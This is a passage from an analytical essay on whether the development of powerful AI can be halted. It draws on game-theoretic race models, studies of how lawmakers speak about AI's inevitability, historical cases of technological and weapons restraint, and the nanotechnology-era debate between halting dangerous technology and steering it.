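Competition can also make a technology more dangerous even when everyone involved would prefer to be careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard model of this problem, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

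The winner then switches on its AI. The project succeeds with probability *s*, which depends only on the winner's precautions, and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability *μ* determines how much a team can gain by skipping precautions. When *μ* is large, differences in skill usually decide the race and skipping precautions helps little, but when *μ* is small, a team that skips them can easily beat a more skilled one.

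Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*:

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*.
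- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of *ε*. This costs it *ε*/*n*.

Teams keep cutting precautions until further cuts would hurt them as much as help them, which happens at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ* is at least *en*, they take every precaution. With two bitter enemies and *μ* = 1, safety is 1/2, so the race ends in disaster half the time. With five such teams, safety falls to 1/5 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Each extra team makes the others less likely to win, so they have less to lose by being reckless.

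How many precautions teams take depends on what they know about each other. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams skip more precautions than strong ones to compensate. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the second team. Suppose the two are bitter enemies and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, the second team could overtake it only by dropping all precautions, and that team considers certain disaster no better than losing. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would have a reason to try. The leader therefore chooses 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

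The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 1:

| Enmity (*e*) | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own. At both levels of enmity in the table, going from two teams to five raises the risk whatever the teams know. But Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. At *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

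Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that the case of complete ignorance was close to reality, because AI developers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Developers know more now, since companies publish test results with each new system and rivals can see roughly who is ahead. But test results for a finished system don't show who will be able to build the next one, so reality is probably somewhere between the model's cases.

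People sometimes cite the model as evidence that a race to powerful AI is unstoppable. It cannot show this, because it assumes that no team can stay out and that one always wins and switches its system on. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, although a company might find that customers prefer a more reliable product. The model does explain why teams that would like to be careful might not be. The paper treats some of the conditions as changeable, and recommends building trust, sharing discoveries, merging teams, and agreeing to take more precautions than each team would choose on its own.

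### Two countries that can abstain

A simpler example includes the missing option. Two countries each decide whether to build powerful AI, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are invented and show how much each country values each outcome:

| | The other abstains | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Abstain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Build** | 3 | 1 |

Both countries would most prefer that neither builds, perhaps because they think the technology is dangerous, but each fears being the only one without it. Let *p* be the probability one country assigns to the other abstaining. Abstaining is worth 4 if the other country abstains and 0 if it builds, for an average of 4*p*. Building is worth 3 if the other abstains and 1 if it builds, for an average of 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Abstaining is therefore better when *p* is above one half.

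Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, one in which both countries abstain and one in which both build. Each would rather abstain if it trusted the other to do the same, so trust alone can stop the race. Inspections might help by showing each country that the other is keeping its word, but neither needs the threat of punishment to comply.

If building alone is worth 5 instead of 3, because the first country to build powerful AI would gain a decisive advantage, then each country does better by building whatever the other does. It gets 5 rather than 4 if the other abstains, and 1 rather than 0 if the other builds, so *p* no longer matters. In this prisoner's dilemma, both countries will build and get 1 each, although both would prefer to abstain and get 4 each.

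In the second game, an agreement would need enforcement. Trust is not enough, because a country that fully trusts its rival to abstain has the most tempting opportunity to cheat. In this example, a penalty of more than one point for building would make abstaining the better choice whatever the other country did. The penalty could be sanctions, loss of access to advanced chips, or retaliation in another area, but it has to be likely enough that both countries take it into account.

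People who disagree about whether anyone can stop powerful AI often disagree about which of these games the great powers are playing. That depends partly on how dangerous the powers think the technology is. Suppose that building alone is worth 5 if a country keeps control of its AI and 0 if it loses control. A country that puts the chance of losing control at 25% should value building alone at 3.75, which is less than the 4 it gets when both abstain. If the same risk applies when both build, the second game becomes an assurance game again, but a demanding one, because each country should abstain only if it thinks the other is more than 75% likely to abstain. Evidence that powerful AI is hard to control could therefore make an agreement easier to reach, while evidence that it is easy to control would have the opposite effect.

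### How expecting a race can start one

In the first game, each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If each thinks the other is 60% likely to abstain, abstaining is worth 2.4 and building 2.2, so both abstain. If a widely read report then persuades both governments that a race is under way, and each lowers its estimate to 40%, abstaining is worth 1.6 and building 1.8, so both build. The report will appear to have been right, although the technology has not changed and neither country wants it more than before.

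A belief about how much the winner gains can do similar damage. A government convinced that the first country to build powerful AI will dominate the others may value building alone at 5 instead of 3. Trust is then no longer enough to sustain cooperation, and the countries need enforcement.

Fisher and Severini end their essay by objecting that people who believe such AI is inevitable feel immense pressure to build it first. If it does become inevitable, they argue, this will be largely because "enough powerful competitors within the AI space have come to believe it is so". They would like governments and companies to admit how hard such predictions are, since acknowledging uncertainty would leave them more room to choose. Their evidence is mostly what prominent believers and skeptics have written, and they do not show that any government or company would have held back had it believed otherwise.

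The objection applies to companies as well as countries. In a 2015 email, before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman suggested that powerful AI was coming anyway and that a more responsible group should build it first. A founder who acts on this reasoning adds another team to the race, which usually raises the risk in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. But all the teams in that model have the same attitude to safety, so it does not cover the case such founders have in mind, in which the newcomer is more careful than the others.

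In the second game, by contrast, a country should build regardless of what it expects its rival to do, so believing that the rival will build does not change its decision. The belief can still do harm earlier, when negotiators have to design a penalty and persuade both sides to accept it. They are unlikely to put years into this if they think the outcome is already settled.

### Do lawmakers believe it?

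Whether the belief affects policy depends on who holds it. Leach looked for it in six hearings on the "Oversight of AI" that a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one witnesses testified for a total of 15 hours. Leach picked out passages of one to six lines from the testimony and grouped them into themes. The three main themes were that AI is inevitable, that it will bring tremendous benefits, and that American companies are building it in line with American values.

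William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, told the senators that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", because the algorithms are public and anyone can send software across the world. Senator Cory Booker said there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle". Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, told the experts who wanted a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared the situation to a gold rush. Leach also quotes Altman, who contrasted giving society time to adjust to the technology with building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. Leach objects that this leaves out the option of not building it.

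Leach concludes that senators adopted the premise from the industry and that it led Blumenthal to dismiss any law to slow AI down. The quotations support a more modest conclusion. Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker cannot have taken the genie metaphor from Dally's testimony. Blumenthal complained that the gold rush had "no rules" and too few law enforcers, which suggests he wanted regulation but doubted that a pause was achievable. Two witnesses at the hearing where he spoke, Russell and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause, so the senators also heard from people who disagreed.

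The study has other weaknesses. One person did the coding, and Leach does not count how many senators or witnesses expressed each view. Leach writes at one point that ten of sixteen participants represented industry, but the appendix lists 21 witnesses, eight purely in the tech industry and three partly in it. The study is good evidence that at least two influential senators said a pause or a reversal was unrealistic, but it does not show how common this opinion was in the Senate or whether any bill failed because of it.

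In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) looked for the same assumption in three texts about AI's risks and benefits, each from a different camp. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wants technology to advance as fast as possible. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) focuses on harms that AI already causes, especially to marginalized people. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared the texts' visions of the future, values, views of science, and beliefs about how much influence people have. They found that all three texts present AI's course as largely fixed unless people follow the author's advice.

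That is a very broad meaning of "fixed". MIRI wants governments to create an "off switch" for AI development, and DAIR defends people's right to refuse to build harmful systems, so both evidently think people can stop AI systems from being built. By this standard, a doctor who warns a patient to give up smoking would also be a determinist. The comparison does show that people who fear AI can use the language of inevitability as readily as people who sell it, but it covers only one text from each camp, so it cannot show how common this is. Oldenburg and Papyshev also say they have not traced how such ideas reach policymakers.

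They do cite more direct evidence about governments. In 2022, Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach examined AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, and found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach argued that this creates a "lock-in", because a government that has invested money and made promises needs the technology to arrive to earn a return and fulfill those promises. A forecast could plausibly help fulfill itself this way, even if governments do not fear one another. But politicians also call things inevitable to justify what they already wanted to do, so the documents may reflect a decision to invest rather than explain it.

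### Can a self-fulfilling belief be correct?

A believer can accept all of this and reply that a belief may reinforce itself and still be correct. In a bank run, for example, a depositor who expects others to withdraw their money is sensible to withdraw hers first, even though the withdrawals ruin the bank. Similarly, suppose a country in the first game correctly thinks its rival is 70% likely to build. Building is worth 1.6 to it and abstaining 1.2, so it should build. Learning that its rival is building out of fear would not change this, because the country still gets 0 if it abstains and the rival builds.

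This reply is sound as far as it goes. It also answers the weaker argument that people should distrust the belief because AI companies benefit from it. Companies may well prefer senators who think a pause is hopeless, but a pause may be hopeless anyway. To show that the belief is false, critics need evidence of how rivals would respond to a credible offer of mutual restraint, and knowing who promotes the belief doesn't provide that.

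However, the reply is much better advice for one country than for both. In the first game, each country can be right that the other will build, yet both would be better off if they changed their plans together. Governments greatly reduced a similar problem, bank runs, by insuring deposits, which gave each depositor a reason to leave her money in the bank even if others panicked. A comparable measure for AI, such as a binding promise to share the benefits, would reduce what a country loses by abstaining while another builds. In the first game, raising the value of that outcome for the abstaining country from 0 to anything above 1 makes abstaining the better choice whatever the other country does. This would not be enough in the second game, because building alone would still be better than mutual restraint.

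A believer who wants to rule out joint action, rather than only advise one country, must therefore show more than that rivals expect one another to build powerful AI. The believer must also show that each rival would rather build it alone than have everyone hold back, and that no penalty the rivals could agree on would be large enough to change this. Current proposals to slow AI assume that at least one of these claims is false. Governments also judge their rivals' intentions poorly, and in some past races the supposed rival was not competing.

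## What does history show about stopping a wanted technology?

People who think nobody can stop killer robots or powerful AI often argue that nobody has ever stopped a useful technology. One real exception would refute that claim. In a real exception, the technology was feasible, somebody expected to gain from it, and they held back for some reason other than finding that it did not work. Researchers have found some exceptions, but many of their proposed examples fail at least one of these criteria.

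### Technologies that people passed up

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, set a strict standard for its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. A case counts only if somebody might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but gave it up over harms that would fall on other people. The researchers gathered candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, and then picked promising ones to study. By October 2023 they had investigated three, which Rick Korzekwa describes in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*:

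- *Geoengineering.* Dispersing particles in the upper atmosphere to cool the planet might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for $1 billion to $10 billion. Climate scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments.
- *Nuclear power.* Italy banned it, and American safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build.
- *Human challenge trials.* Researchers infect vaccinated volunteers on purpose to see whether a vaccine works. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

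Korzekwa thinks social norms did much to stop wanted technologies, especially where regulators enforced them. Regulators are blamed if they approve something harmful but seldom if they block something useful, so they lean toward refusing. Blocking a technology's use can also slow its development, because the cost of a new technology usually falls by a constant fraction each time total production doubles. Nuclear power followed this pattern until about 1970, when regulation and protest reduced the number of new plants, leaving fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply.

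Korzekwa's biggest reason to question these cases is that people may not have been strongly tempted. A vaccine maker, for example, could not have charged for most of the lives that an earlier vaccine would have saved. He cannot tell whether the temptations were worth closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. None of the three cases was a worldwide stop, either. Italy forbids nuclear reactors, but France builds them. The taboo on geoengineering research weakened quickly after the editor of a major climate journal broke it, and the number of papers grew more than twentyfold within two years.

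Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, has a longer but less tested list. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she names technologies that she guesses are valuable and that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, such as fracking, genetically modified food and vaccines against strep A bacteria. She writes that American regulators banned human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed 500,000 people a year. She also mentions unintended delays, such as the one in developing penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mold affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn this into a drug until 1939. Grace infers that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people assume. Her examples support this as a claim about speed, but the penicillin case doesn't show that a technology can be stopped, because the drug was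 eventually developed.

Matthijs Maas, who researches AI governance, has assembled the largest collection of candidate cases. In an online comment, he puts the total at about 160 and cautions that many need much more analysis. His essay *Paths Untaken* (2022), published by the legal site Verfassungsblog, describes some of them. English inventors neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a weapon for spreading radioactive material.

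Many of these cases may fail the third test. Armies had little use for a bomb far bigger than any target. Maas says electric cars lost out in the early 1900s because buyers saw gasoline cars as more masculine and better for touring, but early batteries also gave electric cars a short range. He grants that motives are hard to separate and that governments sometimes stopped because a technology looked unworkable, expensive or redundant. He concludes that in a few cases they seem to have acted on genuine worry about risk, treaty commitments, their reputation or public pressure.

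One of Maas's examples comes from AI itself. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended a ten-year program to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. Other researchers carried on, and AI eventually advanced without the program, which largely fits Bostrom's completion conjecture.

### What the successful weapons bans have in common

Weapons offer a better test than these lists, because states have tried to restrict many of them and historians have recorded the failures along with the successes. The law professor Sean Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, reviewed attempts to regulate weapons under the law of war, from poison to nuclear arms. He found six features that help to explain the results:

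- *Effectiveness.* States rarely give up a weapon that wins wars or reaches enemies whom nothing else can reach. Watts considers this probably the most important feature.
- *Novelty.* The record is mixed. States accepted early limits on gas and aerial bombing but resisted early limits on submarines and nuclear weapons.
- *Deployment.* A weapon is easier to ban before armies have built it into their plans.
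- *Medical compatibility.* States are readier to ban weapons whose wounds field hospitals cannot treat, such as fragments that X-rays do not show.
- *Disruptiveness.* Weapons that threaten the powerful provoke bans but nearly always spread anyway. Popes condemned the crossbow, which let a barely trained commoner kill a knight, in 1097 and 1139. By 1200 it was in widespread use.
- *Notoriety.* Public disgust makes a ban more likely, and campaigners can build it up over time.

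Watts warns that politics, timing and even personalities may matter more than any of these.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) extended this work with cases ranging from ancient India to recent treaties. They count an attempt as successful if it restrained what states did, even if some states broke the rule or it lasted only for a time. In their account, states must first want control, which happens when a weapon seems more horrible than useful. Control must also be feasible, which depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armies can obey it in combat, whether states can verify that others are complying, and how few states have to agree. During a war, fear that the enemy will respond in kind restrains armies more than the law does.

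Their best example of people giving up a useful weapon is the gun in Japan. Tens of thousands of Japanese soldiers carried firearms in the 1592 invasion of Korea. After Tokugawa Ieyasu won control of the country in 1603, his government moved the gunsmiths to one city, put them on salary and ordered very few guns. They eventually made at most 300 small guns every other year, so a century's output would have armed about 3% of the half-million samurai. The policy lasted until American warships arrived in 1853. The case passes all three tests, but one government controlled every gunsmith, and for most of that time no foreign rival threatened to invade. Countries competing over AI do face foreign rivals, and none of them controls every AI developer.

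Watts finds that states sometimes accept limits on how they use a widely deployed weapon when they would refuse a ban. Scharre and Lamberth find that such limits tend to collapse. In the early twentieth century, for example, states agreed to spare certain targets from submarines and aircraft, then attacked those targets when war made the rules inconvenient. Both findings can be right, because states may readily break a rule that they readily signed. That possibility is a problem for a Yale Law Journal comment, *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, which argues from the rules on landmines that the United States, China and Russia would be more likely to comply with regulation than with a ban.

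### Six attempts compared

| Technology | Who wanted it | What they agreed | Did it hold? | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Major militaries had laser programs, mostly aimed at optical sensors | CCW Protocol IV (1995) bans lasers designed to blind people permanently | Yes, so far | Armies gave up little and had not yet fielded the weapons |
| Biological weapons | The Soviet Union; the United States until 1969 | A 1972 convention bans developing or possessing them | Partly: the Soviet Union kept a large secret program | Revulsion and doubtful battlefield value, but no inspections |
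| Chemical weapons | Both sides in the First World War | A 1925 protocol bans use; a 1993 convention bans possession | Mostly, with violations such as Syria's | Stigma, fear of retaliation and, since the 1990s, inspections |
| Antipersonnel landmines | Most armies | A 1997 treaty bans them | Partly: major powers never joined, and five members recently left | A strong public campaign, but mines still help to defend a border |
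| Nuclear weapons | States began or considered 31 to 38 programs | A 1968 treaty recognizes only five nuclear states | Partly: nine states have them | Hard to make, but too valuable for their owners to give up |
| Human cloning | A few scientists and would-be parents | Many national bans; a nonbinding UN declaration (2005) | Yes, so far: nobody has confirmed a birth | Medical danger, disapproval and little demand |

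The ban on blinding lasers shows that states can prohibit a weapon before any army uses it. By July 2024, 110 states had joined the ban, according to the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law. But they had little to lose because, as Scharre and Lamberth point out, armies may still use lasers to dazzle an enemy temporarily, which gives them much of the same advantage.

Without inspections, the 1972 convention banning biological weapons did not stop the Soviet Union from building them. The Soviets joined the convention and then expanded their program, partly behind a civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia's president did not admit the truth until 1992. Soviet leaders evidently thought the weapons were worth the expense and the risk of exposure, so the convention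 did ban something a great power wanted.

The history of poison gas supports the idea that fear of retaliation restrains its use more than law does. An 1899 declaration banned gas-filled projectiles, so Germany released gas from canisters in the First World War. In the Second World War, according to Scharre and Lamberth, Germany used poison gas extensively but never against powers that could retaliate with gas. Bashar al-Assad, then Syria's leader, gassed his own people, who could not retaliate either.

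The landmine treaty was long the model for humanitarian campaigns. But Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left it between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the Russian threat. Russia had never joined, so the treaty had barred them from using a useful weapon that their most likely enemy kept. Norway also borders Russia but stayed, which suggests that the threat did not make leaving inevitable. The treaty has not ended the harm from mines either, as the ICRC cites 6,279 reported casualties in 2024, 86% of them civilians.

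The nine nuclear powers have not disarmed, but countries have started 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs, and roughly three-quarters of those left no lasting arsenal. Many of the countries that stopped had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. Inspections also helped. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), more than a dozen nuclear agreements have required verification, compared with two major ones in all other areas of arms control since 1945. Nuclear agreements can also expire. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that one between the United States and Russia lapsed in February 2026.

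Cloning is unusual because no binding worldwide treaty forbids it. Grace points out that countries have barely pursued cloning or the genetic modification of people, although she thinks modification would make countries more competitive. A scientist in China who edited babies' genes went to prison. But cloned animals often die or develop abnormally, and restraint is easier because any national advantage from genetically modified children would take decades to appear.

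### The race against a German bomb

The American atomic bomb project began as a response to the threat of a German bomb. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the following August Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might be working on a weapon. Many of the physicists who joined the Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb, were refugees from Hitler who dreaded what he would do if he got the bomb first.

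Germany had a uranium program, but in 1942 its army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the research. The scientists who continued never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. Late in 1944, an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing how little they had achieved. By then the United States was spending about $2 billion on its own bomb and had no serious competitor.

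Work on the atomic bomb continued after the discovery that Germany was not close to building one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, had joined the laboratory at Los Alamos because he feared a German bomb, so he left at the end of 1944. Almost all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and in August the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, which nobody had seriously suspected of being close to building its own.

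The fear was reasonable in 1939. Germany had excellent physicists and access to uranium, and wrongly assuming that Hitler would fail could have been disastrous. Acting on the same estimate for years without better information was less reasonable. As in the two-country example, a wrong belief about a rival can start a program, and by the time somebody corrects the belief, the builders may have other reasons to continue.

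There was some restraint even during this race. In 1940 American physicists began withholding nuclear results from journals to avoid helping Germany, an arrangement Grace credits to Leo Szilard and his colleagues. The physicists only had to agree among themselves and did not need Germany's consent.

### Useless weapons and forgotten successes

A skeptic can reply that states give up only the weapons they do not need. Watts leans this way, and suspects that states banned chemical and biological weapons as much for their weakness as for their cruelty. Scharre and Lamberth think this goes too far. Even the threat of gas forces the enemy to fight in masks, which restrict vision and breathing and make soldiers shoot less accurately. They argue that far more armies would use gas if military value were all that mattered. Grace is unsure, and adds "maybe these just aren't useful" to her entry on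 nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

The skeptic's reply also risks becoming circular. After a ban, people can easily decide that the weapon was never much good, particularly if, like the blinding laser, no army tried it in battle. Maas sees the same habit in accounts of abandoned projects, where people assume that governments would have raced to build anything that could have worked. He adds that people tend to underestimate how often restraint happens because they remember the weapons that were built better than those that were only planned.

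His own method has the opposite bias. Maas, Grace and AI Impacts looked for cases of restraint, so they were bound to find some, and some of those cases are probably ideas that would have failed anyway. Nobody has compiled a complete list of feasible, tempting technologies and counted how many were built. Without that count, there is no historical percentage to apply to AI.

History refutes the claim that nobody ever stops anything useful. Japan's guns are the clearest counterexample, and chemical weapons are a good one if Scharre and Lamberth are right about their value. But stopping a technology completely and permanently is rare, and rarest for weapons that decide wars. Delaying a technology or limiting its spread is much more common, and can matter a great deal. If forty states had nuclear weapons instead of nine, there would be many more opportunities for war or accident.

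### How autonomous weapons and powerful AI compare

The factors that explain past bans give different results for the two technologies:

| Factor | Autonomous weapons | Powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the owner | High, so restraint is hard | Enormous if the owner can control it, negative if not |
| Public disgust | Strong, which favors a ban | Mixed, since many people fear AI and also use it |
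| Already in use | Missile defenses are, but weapons that hunt people are rare | Weaker systems are everywhere and earn money |
| Clear rule | Difficult, because the same machine can work in both modes | Difficult, because no agreed line marks a dangerous system |
| Checking on others | Poor for software, better for hardware | Better for large data centers, poor for what they compute |
| Who must agree | Many states | Few companies and governments, for now |
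| Harm from one violation | Usually limited | Possibly worldwide |

In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) applied his own criteria and found signs that the weapons would both tolerate and resist regulation. He judged that resistance prevailed, largely because nobody knew how effective the weapons would be. He didn't expect a ban or a widely ratified treaty on these weapons in the near future, and ten years later states have agreed to neither. Lena Trabucco, who studies military law at the University of Copenhagen, likewise calls AI weapons "too diffuse to ban outright, too consequential to ignore".

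A narrower rule would be easier to verify. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states worried about swarms of small antipersonnel drones could prohibit all small armed drones, regardless of how autonomous they are. Several Cold War treaties limited or banned whole classes of missiles, rather than only those with nuclear warheads, because other states could observe the missile more easily than what it carried. But armies would also have to give up useful remotely piloted drones, and few would do so willingly after the war in Ukraine.

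Powerful AI looks harder to stop on the factors that Maas emphasizes. Governments found it easier to drop projects that needed many years of work, had an uncertain payoff and produced nothing profitable along the way, but AI companies can sell each improvement as they make it. A single institution often controlled an abandoned project, whereas several companies are developing powerful AI. Korzekwa adds that the authorities would soon notice somebody building a nuclear plant, but might struggle to tell a data center training a dangerous AI from one updating a search engine.

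Powerful AI may in one respect be easier to restrain than other wanted technologies, because a system that escapes control harms its owner too. Grace argues that if the people building such a system understood this, they would have no more reason to finish it than to build any other worthless machine. But it is hard to get agreement about the danger before something goes badly wrong. Scharre and Lamberth note that states did not fully grasp the horror of gas or nuclear weapons until somebody used them.

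Autonomous weapons and powerful AI differ most in how much cheating a ban could withstand. The chemical weapons ban has spared many soldiers and civilians despite Syria's violations, and a ban on autonomous weapons that most armies obeyed could do similar good. Korzekwa warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, rules that worked as well as those on nuclear power would not be enough. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program released anthrax over part of one city, but a secret AI program could defeat the purpose of a ban even if every other country complied. Delaying such a system would still be worthwhile if researchers used the extra years to learn how to control it.

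## Why fund beneficial AI instead of trying to halt it?

Many people who think a dangerous technology is coming anyway conclude that they should stop trying to halt it and use their money and talent to make it turn out well. This steering strategy is older than today's AI companies. Its supporters first developed it for nanotechnology, the engineering of matter molecule by molecule, and much of the current argument about AI repeats that debate.

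### Drexler's process of elimination

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler predicted machines that would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. They might repair human cells and make goods abundant, but a self-copying machine could spread like a germ if it escaped or if somebody built it as a weapon. He considered advanced AI a comparable danger and examined the ways of stopping both.

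He argued that if individual researchers refused to do the work, others would do it. If voters in a democracy banned it, a more repressive state would take the lead, and could then rule or exterminate even a population determined to resist. He thought a verified worldwide ban was more promising, but doubted that negotiators could agree where to draw the line. Ordinary biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, as ordinary computing leads to AI, and each step brings medical, military and economic benefits. Inspectors would also have to search for microscopic machines and intangible software. To stop the research by force, one power would have to conquer rivals armed with nuclear weapons, watch the whole world forever, and suppress its own research too.

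Drexler also thought that campaigning for a ban did harm even when it failed, because it used up activists' energy and turned worried researchers from potential allies into opponents. Supporters of steering still argue that such campaigns waste effort.

His alternative was to build "active shields", automated defenses that would hunt dangerous machines as white blood cells hunt bacteria. Engineers would improve the shields by testing them against attackers in sealed laboratories. He thought the democracies should stay far enough ahead of the Soviet bloc to have time to do this carefully, because "if we felt we might lose the race, we might well panic." He advised against a secret crash program, since Soviet leaders would find out and might attack while they still could. He also wanted "fact forums", in which a referee would lead opposing experts through court-like rounds of argument to establish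 what they did and didn't know about a technology.

People who cite Drexler against a halt sometimes forget that he also called for "selective, intelligently targeted delay" to postpone threats until the defenses were ready. He thought pressure from activists would be essential to this delay.

He is least convincing about the shields. He inferred that they could work from the success of immune systems, police forces and armies, though he admitted that such defenses often fail. Immune systems save most people from most infections, but a shield against machines that could destroy the biosphere would have to work every time. Nobody has built the machines or the shields, so his inference is untested.

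*Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter published by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, argues that because nanotechnology's arrival "seems inevitable", people must deal with its problems, however tough. The conclusion follows, but slowing the technology down could be one way to deal with those problems.

### Joy's case for giving up some knowledge

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, rejected Drexler's plan in his 2000 Wired essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because all three can produce things that copy themselves, and because knowledge alone might be enough to misuse them. Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials, but someone with the right information might make a pathogen in an ordinary laboratory.

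Joy thought that a shield powerful enough to protect the biosphere would itself be extremely dangerous, because it might attack the biosphere instead. He saw relinquishment as the only realistic choice, by which he meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge."

His main precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for anyone else. According to the Wired essay, creating such weapons would take enormous effort, but rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily, so the United States would be safer if it never did the work. This is a good answer to the claim that somebody else will build a technology anyway, because when others rely on copying the first inventor, the inventor's refusal can delay everyone. But the Soviet Union didn't need to copy the United States, and it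 developed biological weapons on its own.

Joy admitted that checking compliance would be harder than it had been for nuclear weapons in 1945. Companies would do most of the research for commercial reasons, and inspectors would have to examine their confidential work. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, and to report violations even if they would suffer serious personal consequences.

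### Kurzweil's narrower kind of relinquishment

Ray Kurzweil accepted most of Joy's fears, and said he had helped to inspire them, but he objected to Joy's remedy. *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) argues that nobody could abandon nanotechnology as a field, because the general trend toward smaller parts leads to it and many separate projects are pursuing it for different reasons. It says that a country that gave up technological progress would commit "economic suicide", and that a broad ban would drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on it. A ban would also lead to deaths, it argues, because the research that might produce a deadly pathogen might also cure cancer.

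Kurzweil supported giving up particular designs instead. He endorsed a proposed Foresight Institute guideline against building machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Under another safeguard, which the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle called the "Broadcast Architecture", each machine would have to get its copying instructions from a secure central server, so one that escaped could not multiply. Kurzweil also wanted regulators, technical defenses and computer-assisted police surveillance.

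Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defenses can keep up. People had once feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but by 2000 antivirus measures worked well enough that, by his estimate, the damage was much less than 0.1% of the benefits of computers and networks. This is reasonable evidence about threats that do modest damage many times over, because defenders learn from each attack, but weaker evidence about a threat whose first success might leave nobody alive to learn from it. Kurzweil replied that people would respond far more intensely to something lethal, which is probably true, but they would also need time to respond.

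*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, another reply to Joy, calls relinquishment "a utopian fantasy" and warns that coercive enforcement would turn it into a "frightening dystopia". This is a serious objection to policing every laboratory, but Kurzweil's more limited plan also involves watching people. Anyone who fears a surveillance state therefore has to compare how much monitoring each plan would need.

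### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Nick Bostrom described the general strategy in a 2002 paper, which Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) quotes at length. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential. Rules that some people broke might be good enough for threats such as ozone-destroying chemicals, but not for a self-copying weapon that only had to escape once. But governments and funders could influence how quickly different technologies developed, and perhaps in what order. He proposed what he called differential technological development, which meant slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies.

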